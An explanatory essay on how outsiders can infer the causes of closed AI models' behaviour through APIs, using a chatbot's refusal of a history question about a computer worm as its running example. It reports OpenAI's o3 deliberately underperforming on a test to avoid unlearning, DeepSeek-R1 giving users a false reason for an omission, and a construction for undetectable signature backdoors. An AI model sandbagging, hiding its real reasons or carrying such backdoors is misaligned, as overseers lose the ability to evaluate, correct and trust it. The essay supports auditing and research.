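# Explaining the behaviour of closed AI models from outside: what can be inferred about causes through an API

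## What it means to explain a closed model, and what an outsider can observe

A closed model is an AI model that its developer offers only as a hosted service. The developer keeps the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers, often billions, that are adjusted in training and that the model uses to turn inputs into outputs). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on closed models. People outside these companies still have to explain why the models behave as they do. An auditor may find that a model rates some job applicants lower, an academic may find that earlier results no longer replicate, and a regulator may have a complaint to settle. Most of them have black-box access, which means that they can send inputs and read outputs, including word probabilities where the service returns them. Usually only the developer has white-box access, which means being able to inspect and alter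 the weights and the activity inside the network.

### Four answers to "why?"

Suppose a teacher preparing a history lesson asks a chatbot how a famous computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread twenty years ago. The chatbot refuses, and the teacher wants to know why. Four kinds of answer are possible, each describing a change that would have prevented the refusal.

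The wording of the question may be responsible. If the chatbot answers when the teacher replaces "worm" with "program", that word is an input cause, meaning a feature of the prompt or settings that changes the behaviour when someone changes it. A system cause lies in the service around the model. The provider may have placed an instruction about malware before the teacher's message, in a system prompt, which providers often hide. A filter may have flagged the topic, or a router may have passed the question to a more cautious model. If one of these is the cause, the chatbot will answer the same question once it is removed.

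An internal cause is a computation or representation inside the network that produces the refusal. Researchers with white-box access look for one by altering the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between prompt and output, and checking whether the refusal disappears. A training cause is the data, reward or training step without which the model would not have acquired the behaviour. The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected ingredient and ask the question again, which is expensive.

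All four definitions rely on intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing while keeping everything else the same. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) treats a generative model as a probability distribution over outputs Y given an input x. Adding the service s and the weights θ gives p(Y | x, s, θ), where a training procedure T produces θ. A test for an input cause changes x, a test for a system cause changes s, and a test for a training cause changes T and therefore θ. A test for an internal cause changes a step in the calculation that the model performs on x using θ.

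An outsider can change x almost at will but controls only part of s. They can pick a model, write instructions and switch tools on or off, but they cannot remove the provider's hidden instructions or filters. They have no access to the activations or the training procedure.

The four causes often form one chain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, reports that OpenAI trained the model to be more conservative, over a broader range of risky topics, with users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If the teacher's account carries such a flag, the flag is a system cause of the refusal. The training that made the model react to flags is a training cause, and some computation in the network carries out that reaction. The topic of the question is also a cause, since the model would have answered a question about tulips.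 Which of these counts as "the" cause depends on which change the person asking cares about.

Finding one link also does not establish the next. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measured how system prompts alter the computation inside 17 language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Prompts that set a persona or an output format changed the intermediate representations deeply, while safety prompts barely changed them, and deeper changes predicted larger effects on behaviour (a correlation of 0.761). A leaked system prompt that forbids a topic is therefore only weak evidence that the prompt, rather than the model's training, causes the refusal.

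The teacher could ask the chatbot for its reason, but the answer would be more output and would not necessarily give the real cause. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers planted a note in the system prompt of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The note was worded as the model's own decision to leave Abraham Lincoln out of its answer because it hated humans. The model mentioned the note in its reasoning and left Lincoln out, but it explained the omission to the user as a historian's choice of criteria.

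### What passes through an API

Auditors mostly work through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program use the service without a person typing into a chat window. *Create a model response*, a page in OpenAI's technical reference, lists what a request can contain. The customer names a model, supplies the input, and may add instructions, which enter the model's context as a system message. Other fields control tools such as web search, the amount of reasoning, and the randomness of the output. The API returns the generated text, an identifier, a time stamp and various labels.

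Some of those labels help explain the refusal. The service can report that a response is incomplete because of a "content_filter", or return an error with a code such as "bio_policy". It also reports which of three cybersecurity access programmes it applied to the request. Such an error or filter code suggests that the service blocked the response. A polite apology could come from the model, a hidden instruction or a filter with a canned reply.

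A language model generates text by sampling tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the service draws one, appends it and repeats. Before each draw, the service raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that only two tokens can open the reply to the teacher: "The", with probability 0.8, which leads to an answer, and "Sorry", with probability 0.2, which leads to a refusal. At temperature 1 the chatbot refuses one time in five. At 2 it refuses one time in three, at 0.5 about one time in seventeen, and as the temperature falls towards zero it stops refusing. Because a single refusal is only one draw, an explanation has to account for the rate of refusal at given settings.

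Dobriban notes that setting the temperature to zero often makes generation deterministic, but it does not always do so. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) found no fully deterministic option on closed services, even where the customer has some control over sampling.

Some services also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens. Dobriban calls this extra information "gray box" access. From a logprob of −1.61 for "Sorry", the teacher could work out the one-in-five chance without a hundred repetitions. OpenAI's reference allows up to 20 of the likeliest tokens at each position, but the newest models offer less. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have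 no setting that turns reasoning off. Outsiders therefore can't use either setting on these two models, though they can use both on cheaper models in the family. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and that the setting "will be ignored". A researcher who sets it to zero there may get a normal reply and no warning.

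Outsiders also cannot see most of the reasoning. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but cannot read. OpenAI offers a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, that a different model writes the summary, and that newer models omit the summary unless the customer asks for it. On several of these newer models, a request to include the reasoning in the reply may be refused under the category "reasoning_extraction". Anyone who quotes a summary as the reason for an answer is relying on a second model's paraphrase of reasoning that may itself omit the cause.

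Experimenters now have less freedom even to change x. An experimenter might want to alter one early message in a long conversation and keep everything after it, including the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check against this kind of edit, aimed at people who copy Claude's abilities into other models. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the API returns an error if the system prompt, tools or messages before a block of reasoning have changed. On four other models, the rule covers only accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. The experimenter can have the reasoning dropped and proceed, but then the edited message is no longer the only change. Experiments that start a fresh conversation for every question are unaffected.

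### Where the behaviour comes from

Training usually has several stages, and a model can learn to refuse requests at any of them. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token across a very large body of text. This often means minimising the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p_θ(x), summed over the training texts x. A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to help or refuse.

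Fine-tuning continues adjusting the weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, a person, a program or another model rates the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason before they answer, and says this reasoning helps them follow the company's policies.

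The model's refusal in the worm example might come from web forums where experts decline to discuss malware, from a few hundred written examples of refusals, or from a reward function that penalized every answer about malware. The teacher could see the same sentence in each case.

### Three obstacles

Michaelov and colleagues ask when researchers can draw sound conclusions from a closed model, and identify three obstacles. They define a closed model narrowly, as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs only text. An API that also returns logprobs provides more information than this definition assumes, which slightly reduces the third obstacle.

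A model may change from one month to the next while keeping the same name. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores on one test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Companies also retire models, after which no one can repeat the experiments. Some model names include a date, which helps. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the default version as "gpt-6-astra", without a date, so the name alone would not reveal an update. Michaelov and colleagues would like providers to let users fix an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give assurances that they have done so. They know of no provider that does all three.

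Credit assignment is the problem of separating the model's effect on a reply from the effects of the rest of the service, such as system prompts, filters, web search, the sampling method and stored information about the user. OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations of GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards, to test the model's underlying behaviour. An outsider who measures refusals through the public service measures the model and safeguards together, and can't easily tell what causes any difference from OpenAI's figure. Customers who use a reseller may also silently receive a different, often cheaper, model from the one they requested. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) presents test prompts for detecting this substitution.

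Information restriction means that the service withholds data needed to answer the research question. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and stuffed an old sweater with something instead. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which is odd but possible, and "water", which is impossible. Text output shows only the word the model produced. Asking the model to judge the two sentences is a different task, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that returns the probability of a word the researcher chooses.

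The consequences differ by research aim, as Michaelov and colleagues set out:

| Research aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is a model with public weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that some system can do a thing at all | Yes | Yes |
| Producing candidate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring what a model does | Only in principle, with versioning dealt with | Yes |
| Comparing models | Only in principle, with versioning and credit assignment dealt with | Yes |
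| Explaining a model through its behaviour | Only in principle, with all three problems dealt with | Yes |
| Explaining a model through its internal mechanism | No | Sometimes; training data or code may be necessary |

They concede that if a provider fixed the version, researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as complete commercial products, but not reliably infer why a product behaves as it does.

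That restriction seems right for system, internal and training causes, but it is too strict for input causes. Suppose the teacher sends the question five hundred times in an hour, each time in a fresh conversation, and tosses a coin each time to choose between "worm" and "program". Any filters and hidden prompts the provider uses would apply to both wordings, and an unannounced update halfway through would affect both groups about equally. A large gap in refusal rates would show that the wording matters for this product at this time, but not which component reacts to the word.

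### A scale of confidence

Claims about a closed model can then stand at one of five levels, which the worm refusal illustrates.

1. **The behaviour is established.** The chatbot refuses the question at a measured rate, on stated dates and settings, over enough repetitions to exclude chance.
2. **An input cause is established.** Changing one feature of the prompt or settings, with the rest held fixed, changes that rate.
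3. **A rival cause is ruled out.** Someone proposes that the teacher's account carries a risk flag; new accounts with no history meet the same refusals at the same rate, and that explanation fails. Others may survive.
4. **A training or internal cause is plausible.** A suspected cause, such as a reward against answers on malware, fits the results and has predicted something new, say refusals on a neighbouring topic that nobody had tested. Other causes would still fit.
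5. **That cause is established.** Someone has made the change itself, by retraining or by altering the activations, and the refusal has gone; or the developer has disclosed records that identify the cause, and an independent party has checked them.

Claims about system causes also belong on the upper two levels. The claim that a hidden instruction caused a behaviour is usually level 4, because different arrangements behind the service can produce the same outputs. A returned filter code comes closer to level 5 because the provider itself reports the block, although the code does not show what in the question triggered the filter.

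## Why the same outputs can have different causes

Claims about internal and training causes usually get no further than level 4 because different systems can produce the same outputs. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation. With a closed model, it has three sources: different computations can give the same answers, different training can lead to the same behaviour, and an auditor can test only a small part of what the model does.

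### Different computations, same answers

A program that adds hours on a twelve-hour clock, so that 10 plus 3 gives 1, can be written in at least two ways. One version adds the two numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is above 12. Another looks up each answer in a table with 144 entries, one for every pair of hours. Nobody can tell the two versions apart by their answers, because they agree on all 144 pairs. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to repair or change the program. To convert the first version to a 24-hour clock, a programmer only has to replace 12 with 24, while converting the second means writing 432 new entries and correcting many of the old ones.

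Neural networks with different weights can also produce the same outputs. In many networks each neuron is a ReLU, which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes two changes that leave the output of such a network the same. The first reorders the neurons in a layer, and the second multiplies the weights leading into a neuron by a positive number and divides the weights leading out by the same number. Neither change affects an explanation of the network's behaviour, because the network still does the same computation with its neurons reordered or rescaled.

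Neural networks can reach the same answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. Some learned the Clock algorithm, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the two angles. Others learned the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice it falls in. Small changes to the design or starting weights could change which method a network learned.

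Two models can give the same output on every input and still respond differently to further training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn any neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but whose weights do not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Further training might therefore remove an unwanted behaviour from the original network, but not from the modified one.

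Access to a model's internals does not always show which algorithm it uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR on their own. Each part could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 candidate explanations, most of them incompatible. They also tested two different algorithms by altering activations and checking whether the network responded as it would if it were running that algorithm, and both passed perfectly. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears with size. Until then, an experiment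 that removes the worm refusal by altering an activation shows that this part of the network matters, but may not reveal the algorithm it belongs to.

### Different training, same behaviour

A developer can move a behaviour from the system prompt into the weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes a method called context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to behave without a prompt as the original model behaves with it. If C is the prompt, X the text that follows, p₀ the original model and p_θ the new one, training minimises

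L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. If training brought the loss to zero, the new model with no prompt would give every text the same probability as the old model with the prompt. In practice the match is imperfect, but developers still have good reason to try, because a long prompt takes up space and computing time. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applied a newer version of the method to medical and safety system prompts, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. A provider could do the same with an instruction about malware. The teacher asking about the computer worm might then notice no change in the refusals, even though they would now come from the model itself instead of a prompt added by the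 service.

Different training datasets can also produce the same weights, as *Machine Unlearning* (2019) points out. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes this more precise with a technique called forging. For a model trained on a given data point, another dataset without that point can lead to the same weights. Even someone with the weights could then be unable to tell whether the developer had used the point. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) restates a stronger theorem, in which two datasets with no examples in common produce identical weight updates throughout training.

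The same work describes a less exotic example, an image model that produced pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob although its training set did not contain him. The developer had limited the set to openly licensed images, but most people who saw the pictures would have guessed that it had trained on the cartoon.

### What a finite set of queries leaves open

Suppose an auditor has tested the clock program on 100 of its 144 pairs, and every answer was right. The program could return any of twelve hours for each of the other 44 pairs, so 12⁴⁴ possible functions, about 3 × 10⁴⁷, agree with every test so far. Only one of them is correct addition. Language models have far more inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly that of the early model GPT-2, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of exactly twenty tokens.

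Random testing works well for common behaviour but badly for rare behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a behaviour that appears on a fraction ε of test prompts. To keep the chance of missing it to at most η, an auditor needs about ln(1/η)/ε random queries. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires about 30,000 queries if one prompt in 10,000 triggers it, and about three million if one in a million does.

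Srivastava also finds that choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help in the worst case. If the triggers are scattered at random and the model otherwise behaves exactly like a safe one, earlier answers give no clue to where the triggers are, and the probability of finding one with m queries is at most mε.

### Weighing rival explanations

Evidence that fits several explanations can still favour some over others. Bayes' rule says by how much, and its odds form is the most convenient for comparing two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, given data D:

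P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)].

The odds of one hypothesis against another after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose the teacher sends the chatbot twenty paraphrases of the worm question. It refuses nearly all of them, each time in words that fit the question. The teacher considers three explanations: the model's training, a hidden system prompt, and an output filter that replaces finished answers with refusals. A model that refuses because of its training or the system prompt would probably vary its wording, so the teacher gives this pattern a probability of 0.8 under either explanation. Many filters would return one fixed message, although some might have a second model write a suitable refusal,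 so the teacher gives the pattern a probability of 0.3 if a filter is the cause.

The evidence therefore favours training over the filter by 8 to 3. The likelihood ratio between training and the system prompt is 0.8/0.8, or 1, so the odds between them don't change. If the teacher initially thought the three explanations were equally likely, and exactly one of them is true, the probabilities are now 42% for training, 42% for the system prompt and 16% for the filter.

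More paraphrases can't help the teacher distinguish training from a system prompt. A second independent batch with the same result would raise the odds of training over the filter to 64 to 9, about 7 to 1, and five batches in total would raise them to about 135 to 1, but the odds of training over the system prompt would stay even. If the teacher had initially thought training three times as likely as a system prompt, perhaps because the provider is known for short prompts, those odds would stay at 3 to 1, reflecting only that initial opinion.

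Santos-Grueiro (2026) states in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two hypotheses give the same probability to each observation an evaluator could make, no decision rule based on those observations can tell them apart. He adds that behavioural tests are still informative because they rule out hypotheses that don't fit the observations.

Repeated multiplication may overstate even the evidence against the filter, because the batches may not be independent. Suppose that 0.3 is the teacher's estimate of the chance that the filter, if there is one, writes tailored refusals. The first batch then rules out any other kind of filter, and a filter that writes tailored refusals would produce the second batch about as readily as the model would. The odds would stay near 8 to 3 however many paraphrases the teacher sent.

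To start to break the tie, the teacher needs an observation that is more likely under one explanation than the other. For example, another company may also host the model, and the teacher may have good reason to think that the original provider's instructions are absent there. Suppose the teacher puts the probability that the refusals continue there at 0.8 if training caused them and 0.1 if a hidden prompt did. If they do continue, the odds move from even to 8 to 1 in favour of training.

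These calculations compare only the explanations on the list. The paraphrase results might also have a probability of 0.8 if a router passes questions about malware to a more cautious model. Adding this as a fourth explanation, again with equal starting odds, would lower the probability of the training explanation from 42% to 30% without any new data. Several explanations can also be true together, since a developer may both train a model to avoid a topic and instruct it to.

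### A cause that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues study what happens when the trainer is dishonest. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to accept or reject loan applications. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets anyone with the right key reverse a decision by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

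The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which use two keys. The holder of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is computationally infeasible. Alongside the ordinary classifier, the company runs a signature check that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. The program reverses the classifier's decision if the signature is valid and leaves it unchanged if the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every application.

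The bank could catch the backdoor by comparing the rigged program's answers with the original's only if it found an application on which they differ. Any such application contains a valid signature, so finding one would amount to forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and modern cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the bank can only send queries and that its tests run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

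Someone who could read the program might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with the weights and training data, but only for two simple types of network with one hidden layer. They describe these as a proof of concept and leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors.

No set of queries can therefore certify that a closed model is free of hidden training causes. The theorem is less discouraging for someone trying to explain behaviour they have already seen. The teacher has a refusal that anyone can reproduce, while the bank does not know what to look for. Even if the bank obtained some of the rigged applications, it could prove that something was wrong with them but could not reproduce the problem on others, because in this construction existing examples do not help anyone without the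 key to make new ones.

### Explanations that a user cannot check

Asking the service for its reasons does not settle what caused an output. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour and tells them it's because of their shoes. In their model, a classifier makes yes-or-no decisions using legitimate features and others, such as age or sex, that the provider does not want to admit to using. The user receives a decision with an explanation, and can check that the explanation is true of them and consistent with the decision.

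A dishonest provider can satisfy both checks. It makes the real decision with C, then finds and explains a second classifier, C′, that uses only legitimate features and gives the same decision for this user. The explanation correctly describes C′, which did not make the decision. Such substitutes are easy to find because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no classifiers based on the legitimate features agree with any one decision. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that nobody can detect the lie from a single explanation.

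With more queries, a user can look for an incoherent pair, which is two applicants who have the same legitimate features but receive different decisions. Those features cannot explain the difference. Every classifier that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair, so a search of all possible inputs would always find one, but most modern systems have far too many possible inputs to search.

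In their experiment the search was much easier. They trained 30 small neural networks on a public dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, then replaced four of the customers' features with those of other customers: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined feature for sex and marital status. Changing all four altered 4.25% of decisions, and changing only sex and marital status altered 0.27%. They estimate that if the classifier discriminated, a user would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of finding an incoherent pair. Srivastava's formula gives lower figures, about 108 and 1,700, but an auditor could manage either number unless the provider limits queries.

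The auditor also has to know which features to vary. If the bouncer is turning people away for their accents, testing people with different skin colours and the same shoes may not reveal it. With a chatbot, the auditor has to compare refusal rates rather than single pairs of answers.

### What background assumptions add, and what they cost

Worst-case results show that a cause can be hidden, but they are little evidence of how often ordinary causes are hidden. Someone has to build the signature backdoor and keep its key, and Srivastava's bounds assume a model that behaves exactly like a safe one outside its triggers. Ordinary rare behaviour can be easier to find. In one of Srivastava's examples, someone who lives in a snowy region buys a self-driving car that its maker has hardly tested in snow. Random tests would seldom include snow, but a tester who thinks of snow can drive in it. Accidental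 causes also tend to affect related behaviour. Training that penalised answers about worms would probably make the model more reluctant to discuss viruses and ransomware too, which gives an outsider further predictions to check. Tests with planted causes measure how well such searches work in practice.

Outsiders can often find ordinary causes, but they have to rely on assumptions to make a claim about a particular model, and each assumption reduces confidence by a calculable amount. Suppose an auditor is 95% sure of a cause if some assumption holds, and 80% sure of the assumption. The auditor's overall confidence in the cause should be 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%, plus the probability that the assumption is false and the cause is still correct. If an argument needs four independent assumptions, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 66%.

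If we assume good faith, meaning that nobody has tried to conceal the cause, we can rule out signature backdoors and invented explanations. This assumption is usually safe for an academic studying why a chatbot gives worse answers in Welsh. A regulator investigating whether a lender has hidden its use of age can't make it, because concealment is what the regulator is trying to establish.

Knowing a network's architecture can greatly narrow down which weights could have produced its outputs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) summarises results from the 1990s for tanh networks, in which the outputs on all inputs determine the weights, except for the order of the neurons and some changes of sign. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* shows that queries can often recover a ReLU network's weights up to reordering and rescaling, provided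 that the network has no further symmetries. According to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), there is still no general description of those symmetries for networks with more than one hidden layer.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) studies a family of models that includes language models. Each model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers f(x), and each possible next token, y, into a list g(y). It then gives y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). If two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their lists of numbers are varied enough, then their internal representations match in the sense that one model's f is a linear transformation of the other's.

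The guarantee fails when the models' outputs are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close, but whose representations no linear map relates. They found similar mismatches between real image classifiers that performed about equally well, although wider networks had more similar representations in tests on artificial data. An outsider never has exact probabilities for every input and often doesn't know the architecture either. The theorem also covers only the final representation f(x), not how the network computes it, so it could not by itself explain a refusal.

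Outputs can distinguish between two candidate mechanisms if someone has worked out what outputs each would produce. The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint falls near the centre, where all the slices meet. A Pizza network's score for the correct answer therefore depends on the distance between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues rate networks from 0 to 1, with a higher rating meaning that this distance matters less. Their typical Pizza network rated 0.17 and their typical Clock network 0.85. The rating uses only the network's output scores, so in principle someone could calculate it without looking inside the network.

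The method works because the researchers had already examined the insides of similar networks and learned what to look for, and they also found networks that used neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm. How much the distinction between the two matters also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders, and so share a single mechanism at that level.

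Forged datasets are possible, but *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that the data needed for forging has a vanishingly small probability under any realistic distribution, so an auditor who could examine the supposed training batches might detect forgery with statistical tests. It is therefore fairly safe to ignore forgery when a developer has no reason to attempt it. Assuming ordinary practice is much less help in telling whether a behaviour comes from training or a system prompt, because developers ordinarily use both, and context distillation lets them train a prompt's effects into the model.

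*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that if a system is competent and acts optimally for its goals, its past behaviour partly determines what it will do in new situations. This can help predict what a chess program will do, but it is a poor basis for explaining the worm refusal, because the refusal may well be a mistake the developer never intended.

Most people would guess that the clock program uses the rule rather than the table, because the rule is shorter. In the odds calculation, this preference for simplicity is a higher starting probability, so it can favour one explanation when the data fit both equally well. But simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiment, and it can also mislead. Before Zhong and colleagues published their results, the natural guess for a network doing clock arithmetic would have been the Clock algorithm, which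 other researchers had already found in a similar network. That guess would have been wrong for many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained.

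## Experiments that vary the input

Outsiders can run a true causal experiment on a closed model's input because they write it themselves. The other three kinds of cause are largely out of their reach. To test an input, they decide at random which requests contain the feature they want to study, keep the rest of the request the same, and count how often the replies differ. This is easier than testing a drug in one way, because an experimenter can send a chatbot both versions of a question, each in a new conversation, while a patient who has taken a drug can't go back to being untreated.

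### The average effect of a feature

Take the teacher whose chatbot refuses a history question about a computer worm. For any such question q, let r₁(q) be the probability of a refusal when the question contains the word "worm", and r₀(q) the probability when it contains "program" instead. The average treatment effect is the mean difference over all the questions the teacher cares about:

ATE = E[ r₁(q) − r₀(q) ].

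Old chat logs are a poor way to estimate this. People who write "worm" may also ask for working code more often, and either the word or the request for code could explain a higher refusal rate in their chats. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in reward models, which score replies during training. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, the difference between the scores of negative and positive reviews reflects both sentiment and typos. Choosing the wording at random, as in the earlier coin toss, avoids this problem because the two groups of requests then differ in other ways only by chance.

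Suppose the chatbot refuses 124 of 200 requests with "worm" and 62 of 200 with "program". The refusal rates are 62% and 31%, so the estimated effect is 31 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between repeated experiments, is

SE = √( 0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.31 × 0.69/200 ) ≈ 0.047.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 22 to 40 points. With ten requests per wording, 6 refusals for one and 3 for the other would give an interval from about −12 to 72 points. Because that interval includes zero, the teacher couldn't rule out that the word makes no difference.

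The calculation assumes that the replies are independent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats repeated calls as independent when each starts a fresh conversation with the same prompt and settings. Replies to 200 questions in one long chat would not be independent, because the model's earlier refusals would become part of the input for its later replies.

### One prompt or many

If all 400 requests were the same question in two wordings, the interval would be right for that question but might be badly wrong for others. The word might add 60 points to the refusal rate for a question about how a worm spread and nothing for a question about who wrote it. Suppose the teacher tests m questions, with k replies to each wording of each question, and the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of τ. The standard error of the average effect is then

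SE = √( τ²/m + σ²/(mk) ),

where σ² is the random variation between replies, about 0.45 in the example. Collecting more replies to the same questions shrinks only the second term. If τ is 20 points, the same 400 replies give very different margins of error:

| Questions | Replies per wording of each question | 95% margin for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | about ±40 points |
| 20 | 10 | about ±13 points |
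| 200 | 1 | about ±10 points |

With only one question, the teacher couldn't even calculate the ±40, because the data would contain no information about τ.

Psychologists and linguists have known about this mistake since 1973, when Clark called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recommends their usual remedy, a mixed-effects model. For the teacher, one version would be

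log odds of refusal = (α + a_q) + (β + b_q) × W,

where W is 1 for "worm" and 0 for "program". The terms a_q and b_q allow each question to have its own refusal rate and its own sensitivity to the word, and β is the typical effect.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that the opposite design, with one reply per prompt, can lead an experimenter to mistake random variation for an effect of the wording, because a single reply may be far from typical for its prompt. Collecting several replies to each of many prompts lets the experimenter separate the two.

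*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises planning the sample size around independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the total number of replies. Distinct prompts may not be independent, however. If the teacher's twenty questions are four paraphrases each of five originals, the independent units are the five originals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could make standard errors more than three times larger on popular tests.

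Because requests are cheap, an experimenter can also easily test many edits and report only the one that worked. If twenty edits have no effect and each is tested at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends choosing the main comparisons in advance and applying a correction such as Holm's, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping when a p-value exceeds its threshold.

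### Edits that change more than their target

Replacing "worm" with "program" also makes the question vaguer, which might be why the model no longer refuses. Real experiments have the same problem. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya) describes a test in which a model reads in a document that if it scores above 50% in arithmetic, its developers will not deploy it and will make it unlearn things instead. OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed in 31.6% of runs. It might have been trying to preserve itself, or it might have thought the developers were asking for a low score, because the instructions also said that they wanted to see whether they could deploy the model. Edits to make the user's intention clearer cut the rate to 0%.

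Gerson and Aditya conclude that ambiguous instructions fully explained the underperformance. However, besides removing the ambiguity, their edits made the document longer and marked the warning about high scores as something models should ignore or were not supposed to see. That alone may have reduced the warning's influence.

A control edit can separate these explanations. The experimenter could lengthen the document without changing the instructions, or relabel the warning but keep the ambiguous sentence. If underperformance stays near 31.6% in both versions, the case for ambiguity is much stronger. The teacher could replace "worm" with an equally specific but harmless term, such as "spreadsheet", to see how much of the effect comes from specificity.

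Experimenters often ask another language model to edit the input, but it also makes changes they didn't intend. Reber and colleagues deal with these by rewriting twice. To test whether an opening vowel affected the score a reward model gave a review, they added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one example the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the opening vowel had lowered the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the typos stayed fixed and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening vowel made no difference.

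The method assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the target feature. If a rewriting model made questions more alarming whenever it inserted "worm" and blander whenever it removed the word, rewriting twice would not cancel the difference in tone. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, so anyone using it on chatbot prompts should first try it on a feature known to have no effect.

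### Reasoning effort, format and forbidden knowledge
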